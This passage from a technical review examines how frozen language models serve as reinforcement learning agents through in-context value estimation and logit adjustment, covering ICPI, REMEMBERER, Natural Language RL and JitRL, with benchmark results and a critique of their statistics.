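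The condition did not always hold. In a printed rollout from the maze, the agent stood at row 1, column 1, next to the goal at row 1, column 0. Codex predicted that moving left would take the agent to the goal square, but with a reward of 0 and without ending the episode. It then wrote in a hint that the square was not the goal, contradicting the coordinates in the same line. Brooks and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor rollout policy, but this rollout went wrong on its first step, before the rollout policy had chosen an action. The example comes from early in training, so the memory may not yet have contained a reward for Codex to generalise from.

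In the Distractor Chain, by contrast, the rollout policy caused the error. The agent had mostly moved left in earlier episodes. In a rollout from state 2, the simulated agent first moved right to state 3, but the rollout policy then moved it left until it reached the end of the chain. The estimated value of moving right was 0, although its best value is 0.64.

Brooks and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.1, which adds another bias because the model picks its most probable answer almost every time. If the model gives one action a probability of 60% and another 40%, this temperature changes the probabilities to about 98% and 2%. The rollout policy is therefore closer to the most common choice of recent policies than to their average. The world model's predictions are biased in the same way. If an action earned a reward of 1 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, nearly every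 rollout would predict 0, even if the model's probabilities were correct. This problem did not appear in the six tasks because their rewards do not depend on chance.

The hints also make the predictions easier than they would be in a new task. On the chain, every example includes a comparison with 4, the rewarded state, even before the first success, so the model only has to learn that a try earns 1 when the comparison shows a match. The chain results are therefore stronger evidence that Codex could apply a rule the hints pointed to than that it could discover one on its own.

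### A later test with GPT-4o

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, came closest to a replication. They rebuilt ICPI with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much more capable model than Codex, and used it as a baseline on two guessing games. (A robotics method by Van der Merwe and Jha (2025), in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, shares the abbreviation ICPI, but has the model adjust a policy's settings directly, without rollouts or values.)

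In one game, the agent had eight attempts to find a three-digit code with no repeated digits. In the other, a version of Wordle, it had six attempts to find a five-letter word. The agent entered one digit or letter at a time and learned whether each one was in the right place, in the wrong place or absent. Only a fully correct guess earned a reward.

ICPI never received a reward in either game and played at random throughout. There are 720 possible codes, so eight random attempts find the right one about 1% of the time. On the chain, a random agent succeeds in about 12% of episodes. Arumugam and Griffiths argue that ICPI's balancing scheme assumes the useful data is already in memory or easy to collect. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) repeat this criticism in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, but credit ICPI as one of the earliest language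 agents built on a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The criticism is fair for these games, but it does not undermine the original results, because random play easily produced a first success on the chain. Finding the code once solves these games, so they measure only the phase before ICPI has any reward to work with. They do not test whether GPT-4o would simulate the original six tasks better than Codex did.

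ICPI was also slow and expensive, so Arumugam and Griffiths ran it only 10 times on Wordle, compared with 40 for the other methods. Their version makes three predictions per simulated step, leaving out whether the episode ends. Choosing the first letter alone could take up to 26 × 5 × 3 = 390 calls, because there are 26 letters to compare and five positions to fill. Their own method keeps a written summary of what the agent knows about the hidden word and acts on one guess that fits the summary. It needs seven calls for a whole attempt.

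The prompts for the guessing games included the rule that the correct code earns 1, but with hundreds of codes still possible, the most likely reward for any particular guess is 0. A rollout that follows the most likely outcome would therefore return 0 for every digit, even if GPT-4o's probabilities were perfectly accurate.

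## Asking the model to state the value directly

A language model that is shown some past experience can write down a value for each action it proposes, either as a number or as a written assessment. This takes fewer model calls than In-Context Policy Iteration, where Brooks and colleagues' program adds up simulated rewards instead of asking the model how good an action is.

### REMEMBERER's table of values

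In *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a language model for numerical value estimates. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.) Their system, REMEMBERER, combines a frozen GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, with a table that grows as the agent gains experience. Each row holds a task $g$, an observation $o$, an action $a$ and an estimate of the state-action value.

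After each step, the program computes the usual Q-learning target $y$ from the reward and the highest value recorded for the next observation, counting actions with no record as 0.

If the table has no row for this task, observation and action, the program adds one with the value $y$. Otherwise it applies the Q-learning update with a learning rate of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of targets so far, including the new one:

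$$Q(g, o_t, a_t) \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) Q(g, o_t, a_t) + \tfrac{1}{N}\, y$$

Suppose an action's first two targets were 1.0 and 0.4, so the table holds their average, 0.7. A third target of 0.1 changes the value to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 = 0.5$, the average of all three targets. Zhang and colleagues chose this learning rate so that every target would count equally.

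The experiments used a different target. Most tasks ended within five steps, so the program waited for the end of the episode and used the whole observed return. The discount factor was 1, which makes the target a simple sum:

$$y = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

This target ignores the best recorded value, so unlike Q-learning, the method can't estimate the values of best play from poor play. The table now holds Monte Carlo averages of what the agent earned. Suppose the agent clicks on a suitable product twice, buying the right size once for a score of 1.0 and the wrong size once for 0.5. The table gives the click a value of 0.75. Q-learning with enough updates would give it 1.0, because buying the right size is the best recorded action on the product's page.

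A later system, *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025), stores the highest return observed so far instead of the average, so it would keep 1.0 for the click. The highest return is closer to the value of playing optimally when outcomes don't depend on chance, but in a noisy task one lucky episode would permanently inflate the stored value.

### From the table to a decision

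The table rarely has a row for the agent's exact situation, because Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on tasks outside its training set. The program instead looks for similar rows. It scores each row by averaging how similar its task and its observation are to the agent's current ones, then turns the best matches into two examples for the prompt.

Each example shows a past situation, followed by advice that lists encouraged and discouraged actions. Encouraged actions have the highest stored values, while discouraged actions have values that are zero, negative or otherwise poor. In one printed example, a customer wants a three-ounce citrus deodorant for under $40, and the page lists three products. The advice lists clicking on the first product as encouraged, with a value of 1.0 and a short reason, and clicking on a product that isn't on the page as discouraged, with a value of 0.0.

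When a row contains no good action or no bad one, the program fills the gap with a random action that has no record, so the model may see encouragement for something the agent has never tried.

The model then writes its own advice for the new situation in the same format, including a value for each action. The program executes the encouraged action with the highest stated value. The model guesses these values based on at most a few examples from other tasks. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the returns of similar records instead of asking the model for values.

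The stated values may often have no effect on which action is chosen. Both complete examples that Zhang and colleagues print contain one encouraged and one discouraged action. If the model copies this format, the program executes the encouraged action whether its value is 1.0 or 0.2.

### Results on WebShop and WikiHow

WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million products. The agent gets a written request, searches for a product and buys it, and the environment scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the request. Only a score of 1 counts as success. REMEMBERER started with four annotated steps from one shopping trip and practised on 10 tasks. It went through them three times, skipping any task it had solved the first time, and made 74 updates in all. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on 100 other tasks.

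They compared it with the same model given two fixed examples, and with ReAct, which prompts the model to write out its reasoning before acting. They ran each method with three different starting examples.

| Success rate | ReAct's original example | Second example | Third example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ReAct | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| REMEMBERER | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

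REMEMBERER's average includes a fourth run, which used ReAct's original example and different training tasks and scored 0.40.

The lead of 0.03 over ReAct is too small to show that REMEMBERER is better. A success rate near 0.4 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 0.05. Even if every run counted as an independent sample, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.04. ReAct also scored higher with its original example, 0.42 to 0.37. However, REMEMBERER depended less on the choice of example, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which example will work.

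The evidence for an improvement over the model alone is stronger, since the worst REMEMBERER run beat the best run without the table. But that comparison covers the whole system, including REMEMBERER's additional experience and its use of examples chosen to suit each page.

WikiHow tests navigation in an app of how-to articles. The agent might have to search for an article, open it and find its author's page, and it can earn rewards along the way. On 70 tasks, REMEMBERER succeeded in 93% on average, compared with 90% for the model alone, a difference of about two tasks. When Zhang and colleagues filled the table with human-annotated experience from 10 tasks and skipped the practice, the success rate was 91%. They suggest that practice gives the model experience that fits its own weaknesses, but 91% and 93% differ by only one or two tasks.

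### What the parts contribute

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. They tested some of the variants only on WikiHow, to save money.

| Version | WebShop success | WikiHow success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Without whole-episode returns | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Without random advice to fill gaps | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Without discouraged actions | – | 0.81 |
| Retrieval ignores the task | – | 0.94 |
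| Retrieval ignores the screen | – | 0.87 |

Zhang and colleagues call the variant in the second row "without bootstrapping", but it apparently uses the one-step target with the maximum, which is the standard form of bootstrapping. The full system uses whole returns and doesn't bootstrap.

One-step targets made the stored values much worse. To check the table, Zhang and colleagues added each stored observation's highest value to the reward earned before it, then averaged the sums. On WebShop, the full system's average was 0.86, close to the 0.84 the agent actually earned per training episode. With one-step targets, the average was 0.62. It can take several visits for a reward at the end of a task to reach the rows for the early steps, as on the chain, and three rounds of practice allow few visits.

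For the full system, the two averages should nearly agree whatever the agent did, because the reward before a step plus the observed return after it equals the total for that episode. Their close match therefore shows only that the table records past returns faithfully, not that the values would be right for a better policy.

The effect on performance is better evidence of how much the values matter. On WebShop, the one-step version underestimated the average reward by 0.22, yet success barely changed. On WikiHow, where the agent was earning about 2.7 per episode, it underestimated the average reward by 0.72, and success fell by the equivalent of three tasks. The order of the values may have stayed the same, so that the prompts kept encouraging the same actions.

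Removing the discouraged actions lowered the success rate the most, by 12 percentage points (about eight tasks, or two standard errors), to below that of the model alone. Zhang and colleagues describe a case that suggests why. The retrieved row held only failures, so the program filled the encouraged slot with a random action. Without the discouraged list, the prompt contained none of the row's useful information, and the model could repeat the same kind of mistake.

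Results also got worse when the program ignored the screen while retrieving examples, because it could pick ones with a similar instruction but a different kind of page, where the right action was different. Ignoring the task did no harm, perhaps because the six instruction types used to measure similarity were too coarse to help.

### Do the numbers add anything?

None of these experiments separates the effect of the numbers from the effect of the examples. Removing the discouraged actions also removes their labels and values. A cleaner test would keep the same examples with the words "encouraged" and "discouraged", and delete or shuffle only the numbers. Another test would be to execute a random encouraged action instead of the one with the highest stated value.

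There is reason to expect a small effect, because altering the rewards had little effect in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, even when the prompt explicitly told the model to reason over the rewards. REMEMBERER's prompts differ in an important way: their labels already turn the values into advice. In Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld test, false feedback did more harm in words than in numbers. The labels could therefore account for most of the effect of REMEMBERER's prompts, and the program, not the model, turns the values into labels.

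The model's stated values on WebShop were poor, with an average error of 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned the value function. They argue that it can still choose well because only the order of the values matters, but they don't report how often the action with the higher stated value was the better one.

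A model may also have better information about values than its answers suggest. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested whether linear functions of a model's internal activations could predict state-action values. They could in two environments, even when the model chose the worse action. So a bad choice or a bad stated value is weak evidence that the model has no usable estimate, though REMEMBERER can use only what the model writes.

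### Values written as text

A numeric value does not include the reason it is high or low. On the chain, averaging three episodes gave moving right from state 2 a value of only 0.35. A written assessment could include the cause of the low average: "Leads to the goal in two of three attempts. The third failed because the agent tried the goal one state too early." An agent that reads this can correct the later mistake as well as choose the first move.

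In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a version of reinforcement learning around such assessments. Their language value function is a description of what tends to happen after a state, or after an action in that state, when the agent follows a given policy. The idea comes from an earlier 2024 paper, also titled *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, which modelled it on how people judge progress towards a goal such as opening a door.

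The assessments come from experience in two ways that mirror the two basic methods for numbers. In the Monte Carlo version, a language model reads several complete episodes and summarises them. In the bootstrapped version, it reads short stretches of experience together with written assessments of the states they lead to:

$$V^L(s) \approx G_1\Big(\big\{\,G_2\big(d_n,\; V^L(s'_n)\big)\big\}_{n=1}^{K}\Big)$$

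Here $d_n$ describes what happened in the $n$-th stretch, $s'_n$ is the state where it ended, and $K$ is the number of stretches. $G_1$ and $G_2$ are both prompts to a language model. $G_2$ replaces the plus sign in the Bellman equation by merging what just happened with the assessment of what comes next. $G_1$ replaces the average by merging the $K$ results into one text. The model then chooses an action using another prompt, which lists the candidate actions with their assessments.

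The likeness to the Bellman equation is only an analogy, because a sum of two numbers has one correct answer, while a model can merge two texts in many ways, leave things out or add errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs a theoretical foundation.

### Which parts the researchers trained

The tests ranged from a fully frozen system to one in which both the policy and the value function were trained.

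| Task | Policy | Value function | Merging of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Frozen GPT-4o mini | Frozen GPT-4o mini | Frozen GPT-4o mini |
| Breakthrough, a board game | Search program | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen Llama 3.1 70B |
| Tic-tac-toe and Frozen Lake | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen Llama 3.1 70B |

The maze experiments are the only ones that use value prompting with a frozen model. For each available move, the program made the move, continued with random moves for a few steps and asked the model to assess the resulting position. It repeated this several times and had the model combine the assessments. The next table gives average rewards in two mazes. Rewards closer to zero are better.

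| Method | Double T maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the action | −27.3 | −27.1 |
| Ask for assessments without looking ahead | −18.3 | −33.6 |
| One continuation of 3 steps per move | −17.9 | −20.9 |
| Eight continuations of 3 steps per move | −11.2 | −12.2 |

Asking for assessments alone raised the average in one maze and lowered it in the other, where the results varied widely. The consistent gains came with the continuations, which gave the model information about walls and routes that the action-prompted model never received. With four possible moves, the last method takes roughly $4 \times 8 \times 3 = 96$ extra steps in the maze for each real move. A fair test of values against actions would give the model the same continuations and ask for the next move without any written assessments.

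In one printed example, the agent stood with walls above and below it. Without the look-ahead continuations, the model missed the lower wall and recommended moving down. With them, it identified that the move had failed but still rated it favourably because later random moves had brought the agent closer to the goal, even though the blocked move had contributed nothing to that progress.

In Breakthrough, two players race their pawns across a board. Feng and colleagues used a five-by-five board, asked models which side was winning, and compared the answers with simulated games. The best prompted model was right 61% of the time, when guessing would score 50%, so prompted assessments can be very unreliable in an unfamiliar game. After training on merged assessments, the small Llama model was right more than 85% of the time. The larger model that wrote the training texts was among the weak prompted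 models, so the improvement came from looking ahead rather than from copying a stronger model.

In tic-tac-toe, training both the policy and the value function raised the win rate against a random opponent from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the system beat a model trained with PPO. On Frozen Lake, the same setup learned faster and more steadily than a standard reinforcement learning method, with and without slippery ice. Feng and colleagues had to limit the choice to moves the policy had proposed, because the value model produced unfounded assessments of moves it had not seen in training. The value model also forgot earlier positions quickly, so they mixed in data from the last three rounds of training.

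### Ranking actions by number or by text

The assessments in tic-tac-toe and Frozen Lake also end with a number, so they show what happens when a model has both a verbal assessment and a number. In one tic-tac-toe position, O could win immediately by taking square 9. The value model gave this move and three others 0.9, and the model that chose among them took square 7.

The tie was not really an error. Each of the other three moves creates at least two ways to win, and X can block only one, so all four moves win against any defence and have the same value without discounting. A discount factor below 1 would have ranked the immediate win first. The texts didn't break the tie either, although the assessment of square 9 mentioned that O could win there. After training, the policy proposed only square 9, so there were no other moves to compare it with.

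On Frozen Lake, the model that chose the action followed the text over the number. The prompt defined the number as −0.1 for each square between the player and the goal, which is a hand-made score rather than an expected return. In one position, the value model gave −0.4 to a move left into the edge of the board and −0.5 to a move up. Under the prompt's rule, these values should have been swapped, since the player was five squares from the goal and moving up would make it four. The model that chose the action noted the numbers but moved up because the written strategies favoured it. Following the text avoided an error here, but a persuasive text could also lead the model to ignore a correct number.

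Actions can always be ranked by numerical values, though the ranking may be wrong. A program can also average the numbers over many episodes, subtract a state value to get an advantage, and compare them with the returns that follow. Text descriptions such as "promising but risky" and "safe but slow" have no built-in order, and a model comparing such descriptions could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

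Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this requirement explicit in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*. They assume that the assessments of the actions in a state can be put in one consistent order, and suggest scoring how positive each text is, which turns it back into a number. They also prove that a fully trained text critic (a model that assesses actions) preserves the order of the true state-action values. The proof relies on further assumptions, which they admit are hard to guarantee in practice.

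Experiments on customer-service conversations compared a critic that describes value in text with one that predicts it as a number. Both were trained on the same conversations, and a separate language model converted each text into a probability of success. On new retail conversations, the numerical critic explained 41% of the variance in returns, compared with 33% for the trained text critic and 18% for an untrained one. For airline conversations, the figures were 28%, 26% and 14%. The numerical critic predicted returns at least as well as the text critic, but it was trained directly on them, and some of the gap may come from converting text into probabilities.

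The texts were more useful for changing an action than for ranking several. Hong and colleagues' main method shows the model a critique of its proposed action, asks for a better one, and trains the policy on the revised action. A variant samples several actions and trains on the one with the best assessment. With Qwen2.5-7B, the revision method solved 42% of the retail tasks and the ranking variant 29%. With the larger QwQ-32B, they solved 56% and 51%. Feng and colleagues' method, which also ranks actions by text, solved 25% of the same tasks with the smaller model and 44% with the larger, below PPO's 31% and 52%. It beat PPO at Twenty Questions with both models.

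## Computing values from memory and adjusting the model's choice

A program can also calculate values from stored returns and use them to change a frozen model's action probabilities, so the model never has to output values or receive them in its prompt. Yibo Li and colleagues at the National University of Singapore developed one such method, JitRL, in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. JitRL turns its values into advantages and adds them to the model's logits, the raw scores behind its action probabilities, whereas REMEMBERER put its stored Q-values into the prompt as advice.

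### From finished episodes to advantages

When an episode ends, a language model reads the whole trajectory and scores every action. On WebArena, a benchmark of working websites, the scores run from −3 to +3 and combine usefulness with certainty. A score of +3 means "clearly useful, and certain", and +1 means "might be useful, but very uncertain". On Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, the model also receives the changes in the game's score and scores actions on the same scale.

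For each step, the program adds up the discounted scores from that step onward to get the return, then stores the state, action and return as a triplet $(s_i, a_i, G_i)$. It shortens the states before storing them. For example, it replaces a web address that ends in a customer's number with a general address for all customer pages, so experience with one customer applies to the next.

When the agent has to act in state $s$, the program retrieves its nearest neighbours in the memory, up to ten records from similar states. Let $n$ be the number of these records and $n_a$ the number in which the agent took action $a$. The state value is the average return over all $n$ records, and the state-action value is the average over the $n_a$ records with that action:

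$$\hat V(s) = \frac{G_1 + \dots + G_n}{n}, \qquad \hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} G_i$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage, $\hat A(s,a)$. These are Monte Carlo estimates computed from the evaluator's scores, not from environment rewards. The discount factor is 0.5 on Jericho but only 0.1 on WebArena, where a score of +3 on the next action adds 0.3 to a return and the same score one step later adds 0.03. A stored value on WebArena therefore depends mostly on the evaluator's score for that one action. The action's later effects influence the value mainly through that score, because the evaluator has read the rest of the episode.

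### Adding the advantages to the logits

Li and colleagues derive their update from an objective with two parts. The new policy $\pi'$ should have a high expected advantage, but it pays a penalty for moving away from the frozen model's policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi'} \;\; \sum_a \pi'(a)\,\hat A(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. A larger weight $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller.

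The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi'(a)$ to zero:

$$\hat A(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log \pi'(a) - \log \pi(a) + 1\big) + \mu = 0$$

Solving for the new policy gives

$$\log \pi'(a) = \log \pi(a) + \beta \hat A(a) + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities sum to 1. In terms of logits $z$, the whole update is one addition:

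$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat A(s,a)$$

In one printed case, the agent is looking for customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The frozen model gives the "Catalog" link a logit of 0.90 and the "Marketing" link 0.70, although the reviews are under "Marketing". Suppose the program retrieves two returns for "Catalog", 0 and 0.2, and two for "Marketing", 1 and 0.8, and that $\beta = 1$.

| | Catalog | Marketing |
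|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Original probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average return | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Advantage (state value 0.5) | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| New logit | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| New probability | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The objective explains why the probability of "Catalog" stops at 0.35. Leaving the policy unchanged scores −0.04, and the new policy scores +0.04. Always clicking "Marketing" would have the full advantage of 0.4 but a penalty of 0.80, for a total of −0.40. So even if the values 0.1 and 0.9 were exactly right, the agent would click the worse link about one time in three.

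Before the addition, the program divides all the advantages by the largest absolute advantage among the candidates, a step the derivation leaves out. In the example, −0.4 and +0.4 become −1 and +1, and the probability of "Catalog" falls to about 0.14 instead of 0.35. Average returns of 0.49 and 0.51 would produce the same shift. The update still solves an objective of the same form, but the penalty shrinks when the estimated differences between actions are small, which is when they are most likely to be noise.

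### Confidence is not value

The update needs a logit for each candidate action. If a model's interface provides token probabilities, the program numbers the candidates, asks the model to pick a number, and uses the log-probabilities of those number tokens. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so the program instead asks the model to state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each action and converts each confidence into a logit.

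Unlike the values that REMEMBERER requested, this confidence stands in for the probability that the frozen model would choose the action, before the program uses any returns. In the Jericho prompt the confidences must sum to 100, so three moves of equal quality get about 33 each, whether they are excellent or useless. Their state-action values would all be high if the moves were excellent and low if they were useless.

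The scale of the logits affects how much the model's own preference counts. The printed logits, such as 0.90 and 0.70, look like confidences divided by 100. On that scale, a model that is 100% confident in one action and 0% in another starts with probabilities of only 73% and 27%, and a single advantage can reverse which action is more likely.

The program also adds actions from the retrieved records that the model did not propose this time, giving each a "neutral" starting logit of 0. Beside logits of 0.90 and 0.70, an added action starts with a probability of 18%. But if the logits are log-probabilities, 0 is the highest possible value. If the model's own candidates account for all its probability, a single added action then starts with 50%, before any adjustment for its value.

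### Actions with no record

If the agent has never tried a candidate action in a similar state, there are no returns to average. The program instead assigns an optimistic value, $\hat V(s) + \alpha/n$, with probability $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha/n$, with $\alpha = 5$, is larger when the memory holds fewer similar states. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 on WebArena and 0.65 on Jericho.

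The algorithm's listing labels 0 a "neutral value", but its effect depends on the other returns. If the example had an untried third link, a value of 0 would give it an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is worse than the −0.4 for "Catalog", a link with two poor results. If the retrieved returns had averaged −2, the same rule would give the untried link an advantage of +2. With the optimistic value, its advantage in the original example would be 5/4 = +1.25, more than three times that of "Marketing".

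On WebArena, then, the agent mostly stays with familiar actions where past scores were good and tries something new where they were bad. This is reasonable when each task allows only five attempts, but it can also keep the agent on a mediocre route, because the rule treats any untried action as worse than average. Giving untried actions a value of $\hat V(s)$ would be neutral, since their advantage would be 0. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this in its successor method, EARN, which gives an untried action no credit in either direction before the final rescaling.

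### Results on websites and text games

The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the frozen model. On WebArena the agent made five consecutive attempts at each task, and on Jericho it played each of three games 50 times. The baselines include Reflexion and EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt and settings after every episode.

| Method | WebArena, all five attempts | WebArena, fifth attempt | Library | Zork 1 | Zork 3 |
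|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.6% | 36.3% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Past transcripts in the prompt | 41.4% | 43.0% | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| Reflexion | 41.1% | 42.1% | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest | 39.2% | 42.5% | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | 47.0% | 51.4% | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

The game columns give the average score over the 50 episodes. JitRL had the best result in every column, and its lead over the agent without memory was largest on the shopping site, where it raised success from 24% to 42%. It also had the highest success rate on the fifth attempt with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the two sites where Li and colleagues tested those models.

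In Zork 1, the update from memory corrected the frozen model's choice in a room with a platinum bar and a deafening noise. The model first chose to take the bar, which is a sensible guess but fails. The command "echo" quiets the room. The update raised the logit for "echo" from 0.30 to 1.50 and lowered the logit for taking the bar from 0.92 to 0.42.

Some of the WebArena gain comes from repeating the same task. When JitRL could retrieve only records from other tasks, it still beat every baseline on all five sites, but usually by less. On GitLab, it succeeded in 38.7% of tasks, compared with 37.3% without any memory.

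The frozen agent was also weak by 2026 standards. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* lists an agent at 75.7% by May, so JitRL's record holds only among methods that adapt an agent without training. The experiments don't show how much JitRL would improve a stronger agent. *WebArena-Pro* is a harder test, with 300 tasks across 20 web applications. The best agent evaluated on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 37%.

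### The same memories in the prompt

Li and colleagues also ran a version that puts the same retrieved memories in the prompt and leaves the logits unchanged. This is the closest experiment so far to a direct comparison between asking for actions and computing values, because both versions draw on the same experience. The table gives average success on the two sites they tested.

| Version | Admin | Reddit |
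|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.46% | 39.60% |
| Memories in the prompt | 48.35% | 54.57% |
| Advantages added to the logits | 52.31% | 57.64% |

Changing the logits worked better than the prompt version on both sites, by 4.0 percentage points on Admin and 3.1 on Reddit. But the prompt version achieved 69% of the full gain on Admin and 83% on Reddit, so most of the benefit came from having relevant memories, and a smaller part from how the program used them.

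The smaller part is also uncertain. Judging by the percentages, Admin has about 180 tasks and Reddit about 125, so the differences are roughly seven tasks on Admin and four on Reddit. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate samples, but the results have no confidence intervals.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of prompting, because a model may overlook the retrieved cues or fail to follow instructions in a long context. Kwon and colleagues' finding that models made little use of the rewards in their prompts fits this explanation. But the logit version also includes an exploration bonus and can consider a past action that the model does not propose. It is also unclear from the description whether the prompt version gave the model a calculated average for each action or only the separate records. In Krishnamurthy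 and colleagues' bandit experiments, GPT-4 explored well when its prompt included averages but failed when it had only a raw list of records. Testing a prompt version that prints $\hat Q$ beside each candidate action would show whether the gain comes from calculating the values or from changing the logits.

Values can also be used to select which memories go into the prompt. *MemRL* (2026) stores a Q-value for each memory, which is the expected usefulness of what the model does after reading it. The program first finds similar memories, then ranks them by Q-value, and the model chooses the action. In a related system, *MemQ* (2026), the value of the top-ranked memory correlated with success at 0.64 over 480 attempts. This could be partly because all the memories for easy tasks have high values, so the correlation doesn't establish that the ranking picks the best memory for a given task.

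### Trained agents, base models and costs

Li and colleagues report that JitRL outperforms agents whose weights have been trained, at less than a thirtieth of the cost. The performance claim depends heavily on which models they compare. WebRL uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on web tasks generated from earlier failures. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares attempts within a group, as ORBIT does.

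| Test | Model under JitRL | Trained model | JitRL | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, headline result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% | WebRL, 46.1% |
| WebArena-Lite, no learning on test tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.9% | WebRL, 46.1% |
| WebArena-Lite, five attempts per task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | WebRL, 27.3% |
| Zork 1, original GRPO settings | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 42.1 | GRPO, 16.2 |
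| Zork 1, best GRPO settings | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 42.1 | GRPO, 40.7 |

The headline comparison uses different base models, and JitRL's figure is for its fifth attempt at each test task. When both methods used the same 70-billion-weight model, WebRL did better if they learned from the same separate set of training tasks. JitRL did better if they had only five attempts to learn from, which is the setting it was designed for. Neither same-model result is decisive, because WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks and a gap of 5 or 6 points is about one standard error.

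On Zork 1, tuning raised GRPO's score from 16.2 to 40.7. Li and colleagues compare this with a JitRL score of 53.0 and describe both as Qwen3-32B results, but JitRL scored 53.0 with Gemini. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 42.1, about the same as tuned GRPO. The two methods differ more clearly in the number of episodes they played, which was 50 for JitRL and 3,200 for the tuned GRPO run.

Running the benchmark with JitRL costs about $290 through a commercial API, while training WebRL costs an estimated $9,900 in GPU rental. Running the agent without memory costs $200, so learning adds about $90. WebRL's training cost occurs once, but JitRL's evaluator adds a cost after every new episode. Retrieval is fast, taking under 50 milliseconds with 2,500 records in memory.

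### What the convergence proof assumes

Li and colleagues prove that the estimated values and advantages converge to the true ones for the agent's current policy as experience grows. The proof needs several conditions:

- Similar states have similar values, and small changes in the policy change the values only slightly.
- Each stored return equals the true value of its action plus noise that averages to zero.
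- The memory grows without limit and covers the states in question. The number of retrieved neighbours also grows without limit, but more slowly than the memory.
- The agent's records of each action near each state grow without limit.
- The policies that produced the retrieved records become ever closer to the current policy.

The experiments do not come close to meeting these conditions. The program retrieves at most ten neighbours however large the memory is, and five attempts at a web task cannot cover every action. The second condition also assumes that the evaluator's scores are correct on average. If the evaluator consistently credits the wrong step, the average converges to the wrong value as episodes accumulate.

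Perfect values would not produce the best possible policy either, because the program starts from the frozen model's original logits at every decision. Improvements therefore don't build up in the logits as they do in a trained network's weights. The theorem's limit is the frozen policy adjusted once by the true advantages. The proof also covers the update without the rescaling step.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find an action the base model would never propose, and that it depends on the evaluator. They also expect text-based retrieval to work poorly where similarity is hard to put into words, as with chess positions.

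### Repeating a good result

Sun and colleagues reran JitRL's public code with another frozen model, Gemma-4-31B. In five Jericho games of 50 episodes each, they counted how many of the last four episodes matched each method's own best score. JitRL matched its best in 1 of these 20 episodes, EvoTest in 11 and EARN in all 20. JitRL's lead over EvoTest also became less clear. Its late scores were higher in two games, equal in one and lower in two.

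Sampling makes a long route hard to repeat. If the agent picks the right action with 95% probability at each of 50 steps, it completes the route in about 8% of episodes. Sun and colleagues also point out that actions that earned points before keep their positive credit even when they lead to the same dead end every time. EARN gives an action at most 0.02 credit if it leads to a familiar score and up to 1 if it produces a new high.

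Much of EARN's perfect record comes from a simpler method, replaying its best stored route. In the last four episodes it repeats that route action by action for as long as the situation matches what it stored, and it did this for 79% of its moves. In a shorter test on two games, removing the replay cut its late scores from 20.8 to 12.0 and from 4.0 to 3.0. The reduced scores were still higher than JitRL's 6.3 and 2.5, so the revised credits may help as well, though the scores appear to come from single runs.

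### Replacing the scores instead of adjusting them

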